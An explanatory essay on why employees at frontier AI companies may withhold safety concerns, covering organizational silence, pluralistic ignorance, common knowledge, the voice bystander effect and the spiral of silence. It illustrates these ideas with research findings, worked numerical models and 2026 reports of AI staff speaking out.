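# Organizational silence and the spiral of silence inside AI developers

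## What organizational silence is and why it matters in AI companies

Organizational silence occurs when many people in an organization withhold concerns and information. Management researchers have studied it since about 2000 in hospitals, police forces, armies and ordinary firms. In a company that builds artificial intelligence, many employees might fear that a system is unsafe without knowing that their colleagues share the fear. Each may have doubted the system for months but kept quiet in meetings, as did colleagues with the same doubts. As a result, both management and the doubters believe the workforce agrees that the system is safe.

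It is unclear whether organizational silence occurs in AI companies, because many of their employees have spoken out. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that in February 2026 experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warned of growing dangers, and some quit in protest. In July, more than a thousand employees signed a public statement about the pace of AI development.

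The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, also covers DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Employees can see unreleased models, safety test results and the arguments that lead to a decision to release, which outsiders cannot. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after the model was broadly deployed inside the company. Companies may also run models internally under looser conditions than the public gets. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that developers have often not put internal safeguards in place. When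 employees say nothing about these matters, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Voice and silence

Employee voice means raising a concern, idea or disagreement at work with someone who could act on it. Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern or relevant information. As *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021) explains, this differs from the everyday meaning of silence. An engineer who says nothing because she has read the test results and finds them reassuring is not silent in this sense, since she is withholding nothing. But a person who speaks in favour of a release that he privately thinks is premature is silent, because he conceals his real view. Because of this, the minutes of a meeting can't establish who was silent in it. Knoll also warns against inferring silence from a lack of voice, as researchers have done.

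Whether speaking up counts as voice also depends on the audience. Elizabeth Morrison, who has twice reviewed this research, counts only communication that goes up the hierarchy and aims at improvement. Her definition, according to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, excludes complaints among peers and reports to outsiders. Two researchers who share their worries over lunch have not used their voice in this sense, and neither has a former employee who posts a warning online. That warning may still be whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act, inside or outside the organization. Resignation is harder to classify. Knoll treats it as a form of silence, since the organization loses the person who noticed the problem but still has the problem. Leaving after a year of arguing is plainly different from leaving without a word, though both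 are counted as departures.

Silence is organizational when it is widespread enough to be a collective pattern rather than one person's choice. Morrison and Milliken (2000) introduced the term in *Organizational silence*. They asked why most of a workforce would keep quiet about the same problems, which differences in individual courage explain poorly. They trace the silence first to managers, who dislike bad news, particularly from subordinates. Many managers also hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that top management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers ask for little feedback and react badly to it. Employees exchange accounts of this, often second-hand, and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

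*Sounds of Silence*, an essay by Morrison and Milliken for a general audience, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. In Morrison and Milliken's own interviews, 85 percent of working MBA students had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The second figure includes people who had felt this way only once in their career, but it still suggests that some silence in an AI company would be ordinary.

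Organizational silence is harmful mainly because it deprives a company of negative feedback. Errors last longer when nobody reports them, and executives may mistake the silence for agreement. That mistake can lose a company money when it concerns a marketing plan, but when it concerns a test result for a powerful model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

Morrison and Milliken's theory, though, does not clearly predict how common silence will be at a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They expected silence to be more common in mature, stable industries than in those where conditions change fast and firms must adapt, and few industries change faster than AI. They also expected more silence in tall hierarchies and where firms compete for shrinking resources. Frontier developers compete fiercely, but their resources have so far been growing.

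### Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that most others do not. The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924, and *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews the research since then. In one of the earliest studies, Daniel Katz surveyed white members of American college fraternities. Most had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out because those in favour believed they were outnumbered. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) starts from the finding that most students think their peers are more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves.

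Researchers measure pluralistic ignorance as the gap between what members of a group think on average and what they believe, on average, the group thinks. In an invented company of 100 researchers, 60 consider a new model unsafe. When all 100 guess that number, the 60 worried researchers guess 24 on average and the other 40 guess 14, for an overall average of 20. The gap between 20 and 60 is the pluralistic ignorance. The worried researchers guess higher than the rest because people tend to assume that others resemble them, which is known as the false consensus effect. Miller points out that the two can occur together, as they do here. Worried employees can therefore overestimate how alone they are even while they tend to assume that others are like them.

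The error can arise in both large and small groups, and a large AI company contains both. People in a large group can't observe everyone, so they judge the whole group by its most visible members, who are often the most committed. A company of several thousand may look confident to its own staff because the confident people post the most. In a small group, people can see everyone but misread their expressions. Miller gives the example of a lecture in which confused students do not raise their hands for fear of looking stupid, and each assumes the others are quiet because they understand. Ten people in a launch review could misread each other's calm in the same way.

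Common knowledge is a stronger condition than widespread private knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Suppose a test manager finds that a safety test ran with the wrong settings and emails six engineers about it with the list of recipients hidden. All six know about the fault, but none knows that the other five do. Later the manager tells each engineer separately that all six received the message. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, but Maria can't tell whether Tom has learned that she knows, so she can't be sure that he expects her to back him if he objects. If the manager had announced the fault with all six in the room, it would have become common knowledge, because they would all have seen one another hear it.

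This matters most to people who would object alongside others but not alone. They need to know that others are worried and are counting on them. A lack of common knowledge is not by itself pluralistic ignorance, which in Miller's account means being confidently mistaken about where the group stands. The engineers with the hidden recipient list may just not know what their colleagues know.

Some AI employees have used the same idea to explain why they went public. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automated development of AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, expected coordination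 to become possible once people at labs in China and the United States could all see that the others also wanted to slow down. A copy of the list from 28 July, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The anonymous signatures also show colleagues how many people agree, without identifying the signers.

The statement made one fairly general worry visible. It contained no claim that any particular model was unsafe, and some signatories wrote that they might never want the tools used. Signing was also less risky than dissent usually is, since the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, senior figures from competing companies. An employee who signed it might still not know what a colleague at the next desk thinks of next month's release.

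### Five reasons why a workforce may be quiet

A contented workforce and a frightened one can look the same from outside. Morrison and Milliken illustrate part of the problem with a version of the emperor's new clothes. The chief executive wears nothing, and his staff compliment his suit to his face but whisper about his nakedness behind closed doors. This is organizational silence without pluralistic ignorance, because the employees know what their colleagues think.

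| Why people are quiet | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| Nobody is worried | Anonymous surveys find little concern, and people who have left and are free to talk raise none |
| People speak inside the company but not in public | Internal messages and meeting records contain objections that outsiders never hear |
| People fear the consequences and judge them correctly | Worried staff name punishment as the reason, and those who spoke fared worse than similar colleagues who did not |
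| People think speaking is useless | Worried staff stay quiet even where speaking is safe, and speak more after a concern has visibly changed a decision |
| People misjudge what colleagues think | Staff guess that far fewer colleagues are worried than an anonymous survey finds |

Of the reasons employees stay silent, only misjudging what colleagues think is pluralistic ignorance. The same mistake occurs in the spiral of silence, in which people who think their view is losing support keep quiet and make it look even less popular, and in the Abilene paradox, in which a group makes a decision that most members privately oppose because each thinks the others want it. Several of these reasons can apply at once within a company, or even to one person.

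The July statement makes it hard to believe that nobody in the industry is worried. But a lack of worry is still a reasonable explanation for silence about a particular model, because someone can be anxious about where AI is heading and satisfied with the tests of the model she works on.

There is better evidence that staff say different things inside and outside their companies. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London at legally binding limits on what they may say. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose name is on the July list, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were racing towards an AI that improves itself beyond human abilities.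 His post drew over 110 million views. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes public alarm at the odds of catastrophe that AI researchers routinely discuss among themselves, which are 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher. Researchers had been comparing these estimates for years while the public was unaware of their worry.

Fear of retaliation is easy to find among employees, but it is much harder to show that the fear is justified. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and not for her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch observe that almost nobody can prove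 that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining employees draw their own conclusions anyway. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats further dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn as evidence that it is dangerous to let companies supervise themselves. But the fear can also be mistaken. Morrison and Milliken give the example of an employee who dissents and then misses a promotion for some other reason, after which office gossip spreads the belief that people who dissent don't get promoted. Staff who believe this have misjudged their managers, though they may still have an accurate idea of what their colleagues think.

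Employees who stay silent because they think speaking up is futile need a different remedy from those who are afraid. An anonymous reporting line may reassure someone who fears being fired, but it will do little for someone who expects management to read the report and change nothing.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a recent poll by the marketing agency Movchan, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42 percent) and fear of losing equity (40 percent). The poll is weak evidence about frontier developers, because "AI workers" is a much broader group than their staff. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82 percent does not measure silence about danger.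 The percentages also do not show what respondents believed about their colleagues.

An anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta is under way. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, developed it with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The survey covers employees' concerns, the barriers to raising them and the channels available. The answers could help show whether employees stay silent because they are afraid or because they think speaking up is futile. Detecting pluralistic ignorance also requires asking respondents to guess how many colleagues share a concern, then comparing their guesses with the actual number.

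## How an employee decides whether to speak up

An employee deciding whether to raise a concern considers more than what her colleagues think. She notices a problem, judges whether it is hers to raise, estimates how speaking up could hurt her and whether it would change anything, and chooses someone to tell. She may take these steps in another order, and she may end up saying nothing at any step. Maria, the engineer in the earlier example, has learned that a safety test of a new model ran with the wrong settings.

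### Noticing a problem and judging whose it is

Some problems are much easier to mention than others. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full time in fields such as consulting and finance. The 85 percent figure given earlier (34 of the 40) comes from these interviews. People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 percent), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35 percent). Ethical problems and unfairness came up less often (20 percent). About a quarter of the interviewees could speak only to some people or about some issues, and most of these could discuss their own tasks and projects but not the organization more generally.

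Wrong settings are a technical fault, which Maria could mention in passing. But if a respected colleague chose them, reporting the fault also means criticising his competence. And if he chose them in a hurry because the team had two days for all its tests, the underlying problem is the release schedule, the kind of general issue these interviewees avoided. Maria might report the settings but not the schedule, and her manager would think the problem was fixed.

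Even an employee who takes a problem seriously may expect someone else to report it. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) argue in *The voice bystander effect* that employees are less willing to take a problem to management when more of their colleagues know about it. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) compares this to a car that breaks down on a busy road, where every driver expects another to stop. Hussain, Shu and colleagues surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and found that employees were less willing to speak about problems they thought others knew about. A survey can't show that the shared knowledge caused the reluctance, so they also ran experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults, which gave the same result. However, the working adults were responding to an imagined scenario and might act differently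 at work.

The effect remained after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would help, so it can silence people who are neither afraid nor pessimistic. Hussain and colleagues expected it especially where colleagues get on well with managers, because everyone can then assume that somebody with access will speak up. Executives at an AI company could talk with researchers every week and still not hear about a fault that all the researchers know about.

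Common knowledge helps when an objection needs several people, but it may weaken each person's sense of duty when one would be enough. If Maria learned of the fault from an email with the other recipients hidden, she might think that nobody else knew and report it herself. If the manager announced it to all six engineers in a room, she would know that five others could report it. The company may still be more likely to hear of the fault, since any of the six could report it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Maria would report it if she alone knew. If all six engineers know and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is still higher than 60 percent unless each engineer's chance falls to about 14 percent or less.

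Much ordinary silence concerns problems that colleagues already know they share. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew of the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Milliken et al. counted these answers only when the interviewee gave some evidence of the colleagues' views, such as a private remark. So pluralistic ignorance does not seem to explain most of these cases. Yet none of the study's eight categories of reasons for silence is an expectation that somebody else would speak up. The bystander effect may have played little part, or people may not recognise it in themselves, which is a general weakness of asking people why they were silent.

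### Estimating the personal cost

Of the 40 interviewees, 12 feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, 11 feared damaging a relationship, and 9 feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion. Another 8 did not want to upset or harm someone else. These numbers are too small for the order to mean much, but interviewees worried about their reputation and relationships at least as much as about dismissal. One woman at a consulting firm worried less about promotion than about becoming "an outcast in the family".

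Milliken and colleagues speculate that once coworkers think of an employee as a troublemaker, they see even her question in a meeting as an attempt to cause trouble. In this account, they trust her less, leave her out of discussions and stop cooperating with her, so her work and career suffer. A researcher at an AI company may depend on other people's code, data and computing time, and could lose their help without any manager deciding to punish her. A rule against retaliation would not prevent this. She may also lose money by speaking up if she owns shares in the company.

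People often misjudge these costs. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, and so exaggerate the danger. Other employees may never estimate the cost, because they take for granted certain beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied such beliefs in *Implicit Voice Theories*. In interviews at a large corporation, they found these beliefs behind a reluctance to make even suggestions that would help the company. They then used surveys to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and developed measures of five of them. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, one is that anyone who wants to advance has to be careful about pointing out problems. It adds that people may hold back because they feel that speaking would be out of place, without feeling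 afraid.

The five beliefs helped to predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson allowed for other causes. The improvement in prediction was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though it may be small. A false belief of this kind can last for years. If Maria never questions a senior researcher in public because she assumes it isn't done, she will never find out whether he would have minded.

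Rank also affects the estimate. In the interviews, 13 people mentioned their inexperience or low position. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later examined this in a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to stay silent, but that this effect was much weaker if they thought their supervisor was open to input. A junior engineer could therefore feel free to question a famous researcher who visibly welcomes questions.

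A whole team can also share the belief that speaking up is safe. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. Members are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Among the 51 teams she studied in a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Teams that showed more of this behaviour also performed better. It is less certain what causes what, because a team that discusses an error without blaming anyone may feel safer afterwards.

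Psychological safety can differ greatly between teams in one organization. In a study of hospital teams by Edmondson, one nurse said that staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, because the drugs were so toxic. A nurse on another team at the same hospital said that people who made mistakes were put on trial. Calling an entire AI company open or silent may therefore be misleading, since staff might discuss failed tests freely in one team and hide them in the next. Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, because members of a close group may be less willing to disagree with one another. Members of a small, close research team that believes strongly in its mission could find it hard to say that a model is unsafe.

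### Estimating whether anything would change, and choosing a listener

A quarter of the interviewees said that speaking up would make no difference. One man in the entertainment industry said his managers couldn't hear him, and wondered how hard to push. Expecting to make no difference is separate from fear. Maria may be sure that nobody would punish her for speaking up, and also sure that it wouldn't change the release date.

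Fear and futility also appear to affect behaviour differently. *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) pooled the results of earlier studies, covering 162 papers by Psych Safety's count. The correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites. How often an employee speaks up is therefore a weak predictor of how much she withholds. A researcher can comment on every experiment in the weekly meeting and still keep her doubts about the release to herself.

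Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that voice was more closely related to whether people thought they could have an impact, and silence to whether they felt safe. They found the same pattern when they followed employees over six months. If it holds in AI companies, reassuring staff that they won't suffer for speaking would mainly reduce what they hold back. To get staff to volunteer more, companies would have to show that earlier concerns had changed something. The difference is one of degree, though, and some of the people interviewed in 2003 kept quiet because they saw no point in speaking.

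Whether speaking up leads to change depends partly on who hears the concern. An employee's direct supervisor is the obvious choice, but he may have caused the problem, and he may feel betrayed if she goes over his head. One interviewee in financial services liked her boss and thought he would feel that she was snitching on him. A more senior colleague might be better placed to raise the concern, because supervisors give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, according to Psych Safety's guide to Morrison's latest review.

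Passing a concern through someone else may also hurt its credibility less than people expect. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports made through the internal reporting systems of publicly traded US companies. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than on firsthand ones. These records show what managers did, whereas most of the research relies on what employees remember or say they would do. But they cover only concerns that somebody chose to report.

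### How a workforce comes to share these expectations

Morrison and Milliken (2000) trace silence to managers' dislike of bad news and distrust of staff, which explains why many employees of one organization reach similar decisions about speaking up. They write that managers tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening to their authority than criticism from their own bosses. A manager who thinks employees are self-interested may also treat an objection as an attempt to protect the employee's own position. At an AI company, such a manager might assume that a safety researcher who asks for another month of tests just wants a bigger role for her team.

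Such managers keep decisions at the top and seek opinions mainly from people who already agree with them. As employees compare experiences, a few ignored suggestions can convince them that management ignores everything. Employees who feel excluded also become less committed and trusting, which reinforces the process by appearing to confirm what managers believed about them.

Morrison and Milliken expect managers' beliefs to harden when the same executives have worked together for a long time. They expect employees to form a common view more readily when those employees resemble one another, stay in the organization and depend on each other's work. People who train a large model together depend on each other constantly, so news of a bad meeting, or of a concern that delayed a release, could spread quickly among them.

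Later researchers tested parts of the theory set out in the 2000 article. Vakola and Bouradas (2005), in *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence*, studied 677 employees and found three predictors of their silence: supervisors' attitudes to silence, top management's attitudes to it, and opportunities to communicate. This fits the later steps of the model. However, the three measures record how employees saw their managers, not what the managers feared or believed. An employee who has already decided to keep quiet may also describe her managers as hostile to justify her silence.

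### Silence from fear, futility and loyalty

Questionnaires separate the motives for silence by asking people why they kept quiet. The one used in *Silence Among First-Line Managers in Eldercare and Their Continuous Improvement Work* classifies silence as acquiescent when people thought speaking up would change nothing, and as quiescent, which other researchers call defensive, when they feared negative consequences. Silence to avoid embarrassing others is classified as prosocial, a form of loyalty. The scale in *Exploring the Impact of Authentic Leadership on Nurses' Organisational Citizenship Behaviour* also treats refusing to reveal information that might harm the organization as prosocial. Prosocial silence about a bad test result could therefore mean protecting a friend or protecting an employer, which are quite different motives.

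In a research team at an AI company, all of these motives could lead to the same silence in a meeting. A frightened researcher writes a message about the result, deletes it and tells one colleague she trusts. A researcher who has given up complains about the result openly at lunch but no longer objects in the release review, because his last three objections changed nothing. A loyal researcher may think speaking up would be safe and effective, but still leave the result out of his summary because a friend made the mistake or because he believes a delay would help a less careful competitor. He might speak up if he came to think that a faulty release would hurt his friend or the company more.

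Researchers disagree about which motive for silence is most common. SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. *Breaking the silence* surveyed 395 operating-room nurses and found that loyalty scored highest, at 2.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, just ahead of fear at 2.77, while futility scored 2.20. A 33-country study summarised by Psych Safety linked greater acceptance of hierarchy to more silence from futility and loyalty, but not from fear. The mix of motives in an AI company could be different.

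Most of these studies also concern ordinary workplace problems. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* covers 76 studies. The general scale of silence motives that those studies used most often has no questions specific to patient safety. Psych Safety notes that standard voice scales also have no questions about raising misconduct, harassment or fraud. A researcher who thinks a model could kill people may speak up despite consequences that would keep her quiet about her pay, much as the nurse thought toxic drugs were a reason to report mistakes. But a nurse can usually check whether a patient received the wrong dose, while a researcher who fears what a model might do next year has less evidence to show her manager and more reason to wonder whether she is wrong.

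## The spiral of silence and its tests in workplaces

If an employee keeps her doubts about a model to herself, her colleagues have one less reason to think that anyone doubts it, and some of them may then keep quiet too. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this feedback in 1974 and named it the spiral of silence. She was writing about voters, but researchers have since applied the theory to employees.

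### Noelle-Neumann's theory

The theory began with a puzzle in the 1965 West German election. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, the two main parties were level in voting intentions, but expectations about who would win changed sharply. Noelle-Neumann concluded that people had sensed a change in the climate of opinion, meaning which views seemed popular and which seemed to be gaining support.

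*Spiral of Silence*, a textbook chapter by Griffin, explains that the process starts with a fear of isolation. Noelle-Neumann relied on experiments by Solomon Asch, who asked people which of three lines matched a fourth after everyone else in the room, all working for him, had agreed on a wrong answer. Most participants went along with the group at least some of the time. Because people fear isolation, they constantly watch which opinions are gaining support and which are losing it. Those who think their view is gaining express it confidently, while those who think it is losing conceal it. The confident side then looks stronger than it is and the other side looks weaker, so more people on the losing side fall silent, and eventually some waverers change sides.

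Noelle-Neumann thought that when current opinion and its expected trend differ, the trend matters more. Staff at an AI company might therefore go quiet because they expect caution to become unpopular, even while most colleagues still favor it. She limited the theory to controversial subjects with a moral side, where a person with the wrong view risks contempt. A dispute about releasing a dangerous model might qualify, unlike one about which database to use. She also gave the mass media a large role, since people can observe only a little of society directly. Inside a company, the closest equivalent is probably the all-staff meeting, which everyone hears and management controls.

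To measure willingness to speak, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's institute used the train test. Interviewers asked people to imagine a five-hour train journey with a passenger who starts talking about a subject such as abortion, and asked whether they would like to join in. They also asked what most people think about the subject and whether more or fewer will think so in a year. The theory predicts that people who feel outnumbered will more often prefer not to talk. A stranger on a train is a milder threat than a colleague, whose disapproval can last for years.

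Some people speak out no matter how outnumbered they feel. Noelle-Neumann identified two such groups, the hard core and the avant-garde. The hard core have already been rejected by others and have nothing left to lose. The avant-garde are reformers who put up with isolation because they are convinced they are ahead of their time. She considered these committed minorities the only hope of reversing a spiral. A researcher who resigns from an AI company with a public warning could belong to either group, so a few such cases do not refute the theory. It would be strong evidence against the theory if most employees who felt outnumbered spoke freely.

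### A worked example

Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 employees are worried about a new model and 40 are calm. The calm employees always say what they think. Each worried employee speaks with probability p, the share of worried voices in the previous round. If p starts at 0.5, 30 worried employees speak alongside the 40 calm ones, so p falls to 30/70, or 0.43. In the next round about 26 worried employees speak, and p falls to 0.39. In general, p becomes 60p/(60p + 40) after each round.

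The fall slows and stops at one third. By then 20 of the 60 people speaking are worried, so p stays at one third and the worried majority sounds like a minority. If p starts lower, the same formula raises it to one third, so a worried majority never goes completely silent as long as at least one of them speaks. But if the worried are half the staff or fewer, p shrinks towards zero. With 40 worried and 60 calm people, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.14, then 0.09.

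Now suppose the company publishes an anonymous survey in which 60 percent of staff say they are worried. The worried employees adjust p to 0.6, and 36 of them speak. The 40 employees who aren't worried also speak, so worried staff make up only 47 percent of the people heard. If staff go back to judging by what they hear, 28 worried people speak in the next round and 25 in the one after, and the number gradually returns to 20. A spiral can therefore create pluralistic ignorance even when staff start out with an accurate view of what their colleagues think.

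These results depend heavily on the assumption that calm people always talk. If they too spoke only in proportion to the support they heard, the worried majority's share of the voices would rise from 50 percent to 60, then 69, then 77, until the calm people fell silent. Calm employees may well find it easier to talk when management wants a release, because they agree with management. In a company whose leaders constantly warn of catastrophe, calm employees might hold back instead.

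How strongly people respond to the support they hear matters almost as much. Suppose a worried person has a 40 percent chance of speaking when she hears no support and a 60 percent chance when she hears only support. If 30 of the 60 worried people speak at first, 29 speak in the end, so there is almost no spiral. About half of the worried people still stay quiet, but mostly for reasons other than what they hear. A few committed people also change the outcome. If ten of the 60 always speak, 32 worried people end up speaking, because the ten encourage some of the others.

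| Assumption | Worried people who speak in the end | Calm people who speak in the end | Worried share of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm people always speak; worried people match the share they hear | 20 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 33% |
| Everyone matches the share they hear | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Calm people always speak; worried people respond weakly | 29 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 42% |
| Calm people and ten worried people always speak; the other 50 match the share they hear | 32 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 45% |

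A minority can also silence a majority when both sides follow the same rule. Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019) assume in *The dynamics of opinion expression* that a person speaks only if the share of her contacts who openly agree with her exceeds the share who openly disagree by more than a fixed amount. Silent contacts count for neither side. They look for Nash equilibria, where nobody would gain by changing only her own behaviour.

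In the company of 100, suppose that everyone knows everyone, and that each person speaks only if the share of colleagues she hears agreeing with her exceeds the share she hears disagreeing by more than 0.2. If only the calm speak, a calm person hears 39 of her 99 colleagues agree and none disagree, so she keeps speaking. A worried person hears 40 disagree and none agree, so she stays quiet. This is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which only the worried speak. Complete silence is also an equilibrium, because nobody hears enough support to speak first. Everyone speaking is not an equilibrium, because a worried person would hear 59 colleagues agree and 40 disagree, a difference of 19 in 99, which is just below 0.2. Which side dominates depends on who starts. With the same threshold, as few as 21 calm people could keep 79 worried people silent.

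Whether people speak also depends on whom they talk to. In the model in *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020), a minority whose members interact slightly more with one another can dominate public debate, as members of the majority learn that speaking rarely brings support and often brings a challenge. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) applies the same kind of game to clustered networks, where everyone speaks only if each person sees their own side as the local majority. A safety team and a product team could therefore each talk openly among themselves, yet one could go quiet when they meet in a release review.

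A leader can have a lasting effect as well. Gawroński, Nawojczyk and Kułakowski (2014), in *Opinion formation in an open system and the spiral of silence*, simulated a group that people join and leave. They ran the simulation twice, giving the leader a different opinion each time, and the opinions people expressed still differed between the two runs long after the leader had gone. An AI company that replaces an intimidating research director might have to wait some time before its staff talk differently. But models like these can only show what would follow if people behaved as assumed, and surveys and observation are needed to find out whether they do.

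### How strongly people respond to the climate of opinion

On average, people respond only weakly to the perceived climate of opinion. Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan pooled 17 studies in 1997, and Jörg Matthes and two colleagues pooled 66, with more than 27,000 participants, in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018). The 2018 paper found a correlation of 0.10 between the perceived climate and the expression of political opinions. If half of people feel supported and half speak, that correlation means that 55 percent of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45 percent of those who do not. Matthes and his colleagues nevertheless concluded that the link was stronger and more robust than researchers had thought, partly because it was no weaker online than offline and did not vary with study design.

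The correlation rose to 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues they met in their own lives. On the same assumptions, that would be 67 percent against 33 percent. An AI researcher's colleagues are more like neighbours than like strangers on a train, and model safety is part of her daily work, so 0.34 may be the better guide. But it comes from conversations about politics, not about an employer's product.

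Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* reports a 2013 survey of 1,801 American adults about their willingness to discuss Edward Snowden's disclosures of government surveillance in several settings, including work. The odds that someone would join a workplace conversation about Snowden were 2.92 times as high if they thought their coworkers agreed with them. The ratio was 1.90 for a family dinner and 1.42 for a meal with friends. Agreement thus seemed to matter more at work than among friends, though the survey did not examine why. The differences in probability are smaller than the differences in odds. For example, if 60 percent of people who felt unsupported at work would join in, odds 2.92 times as high would mean that about 81 percent of those who felt supported would do so. Pew's respondents were also considering whether to chat about the news, which is easier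 than challenging a manager's plan.

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied political forums on Reddit. They used a language model to propose contentious topics, had forum members check that the topics belonged there, and then asked active members whether they would post their own view. The sample had 439 answers from 58 people in 12 forums. When people thought they were outside the majority, they said they were unlikely to post in 72.1 percent of cases. But people who thought most members agreed with them also said they were unlikely to post in about half of cases, which means much of the silence had nothing to do with feeling outnumbered. Zhao and colleagues also counted people as outside the majority if they thought most members were neutral, a milder situation than open disagreement.

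The results for upvotes, which are anonymous, may be more useful to a company. People would have upvoted 53 percent of the minority views they would not post themselves, if somebody else had posted them. A worried employee might likewise support a colleague's objection anonymously. Members were also less willing to post minority views in forums where moderators removed more posts, and more willing in forums they saw as diverse. These are associations, so strict moderation may silence people, or bitter arguments may both silence people and lead to stricter moderation.

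### Tests among employees

In *Spirals of silence*, Bowen and Blackmon (2003) brought the theory into management research. They argued that employees care most about the attitude of their own workgroup and speak when they think it supports them. They call this smaller-scale version of Noelle-Neumann's spiral horizontal because the pressure comes from peers. They also proposed a vertical spiral, which begins when someone hides part of who they are. For example, a gay employee in a hostile team may conceal his sexual orientation to keep the peace. Because he is always guarded, he shares less with colleagues, both socially and about work, and loses confidence in his abilities. Eventually he withholds his views even on matters unrelated to his sexuality. Conversely, being able to be open about themselves can make people more willing to speak about work.

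Bowen and Blackmon did not test their argument. Their vertical spiral might also apply to a researcher who hides how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, if her colleagues would see that belief as part of who she is. She might then avoid long conversations about the company's plans and so have fewer chances to mention a failed test.

The most direct workplace test comes from the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia. Petrič and Orehek (2024), in *Expressing opinions about information security in an organization*, invited all 6,608 employees to take a survey and analysed 504 complete responses. They asked employees how likely they were to join discussions about information security with coworkers and with management. They also asked what employees themselves thought, what they believed their coworkers thought, and how much they expected colleagues to punish them socially.

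Contrary to the theory's simplest prediction, a match between an employee's opinion and the perceived opinion of coworkers did not by itself predict willingness to speak, either to coworkers or to management. The best predictor was the employee's own opinion. Those who favoured security measures were more willing to talk about them, which Petrič and Orehek had expected because such employees agree with management. The perceived opinion of coworkers mattered mainly among these supporters, who were much less willing to speak, especially to coworkers, if they thought their coworkers disagreed.

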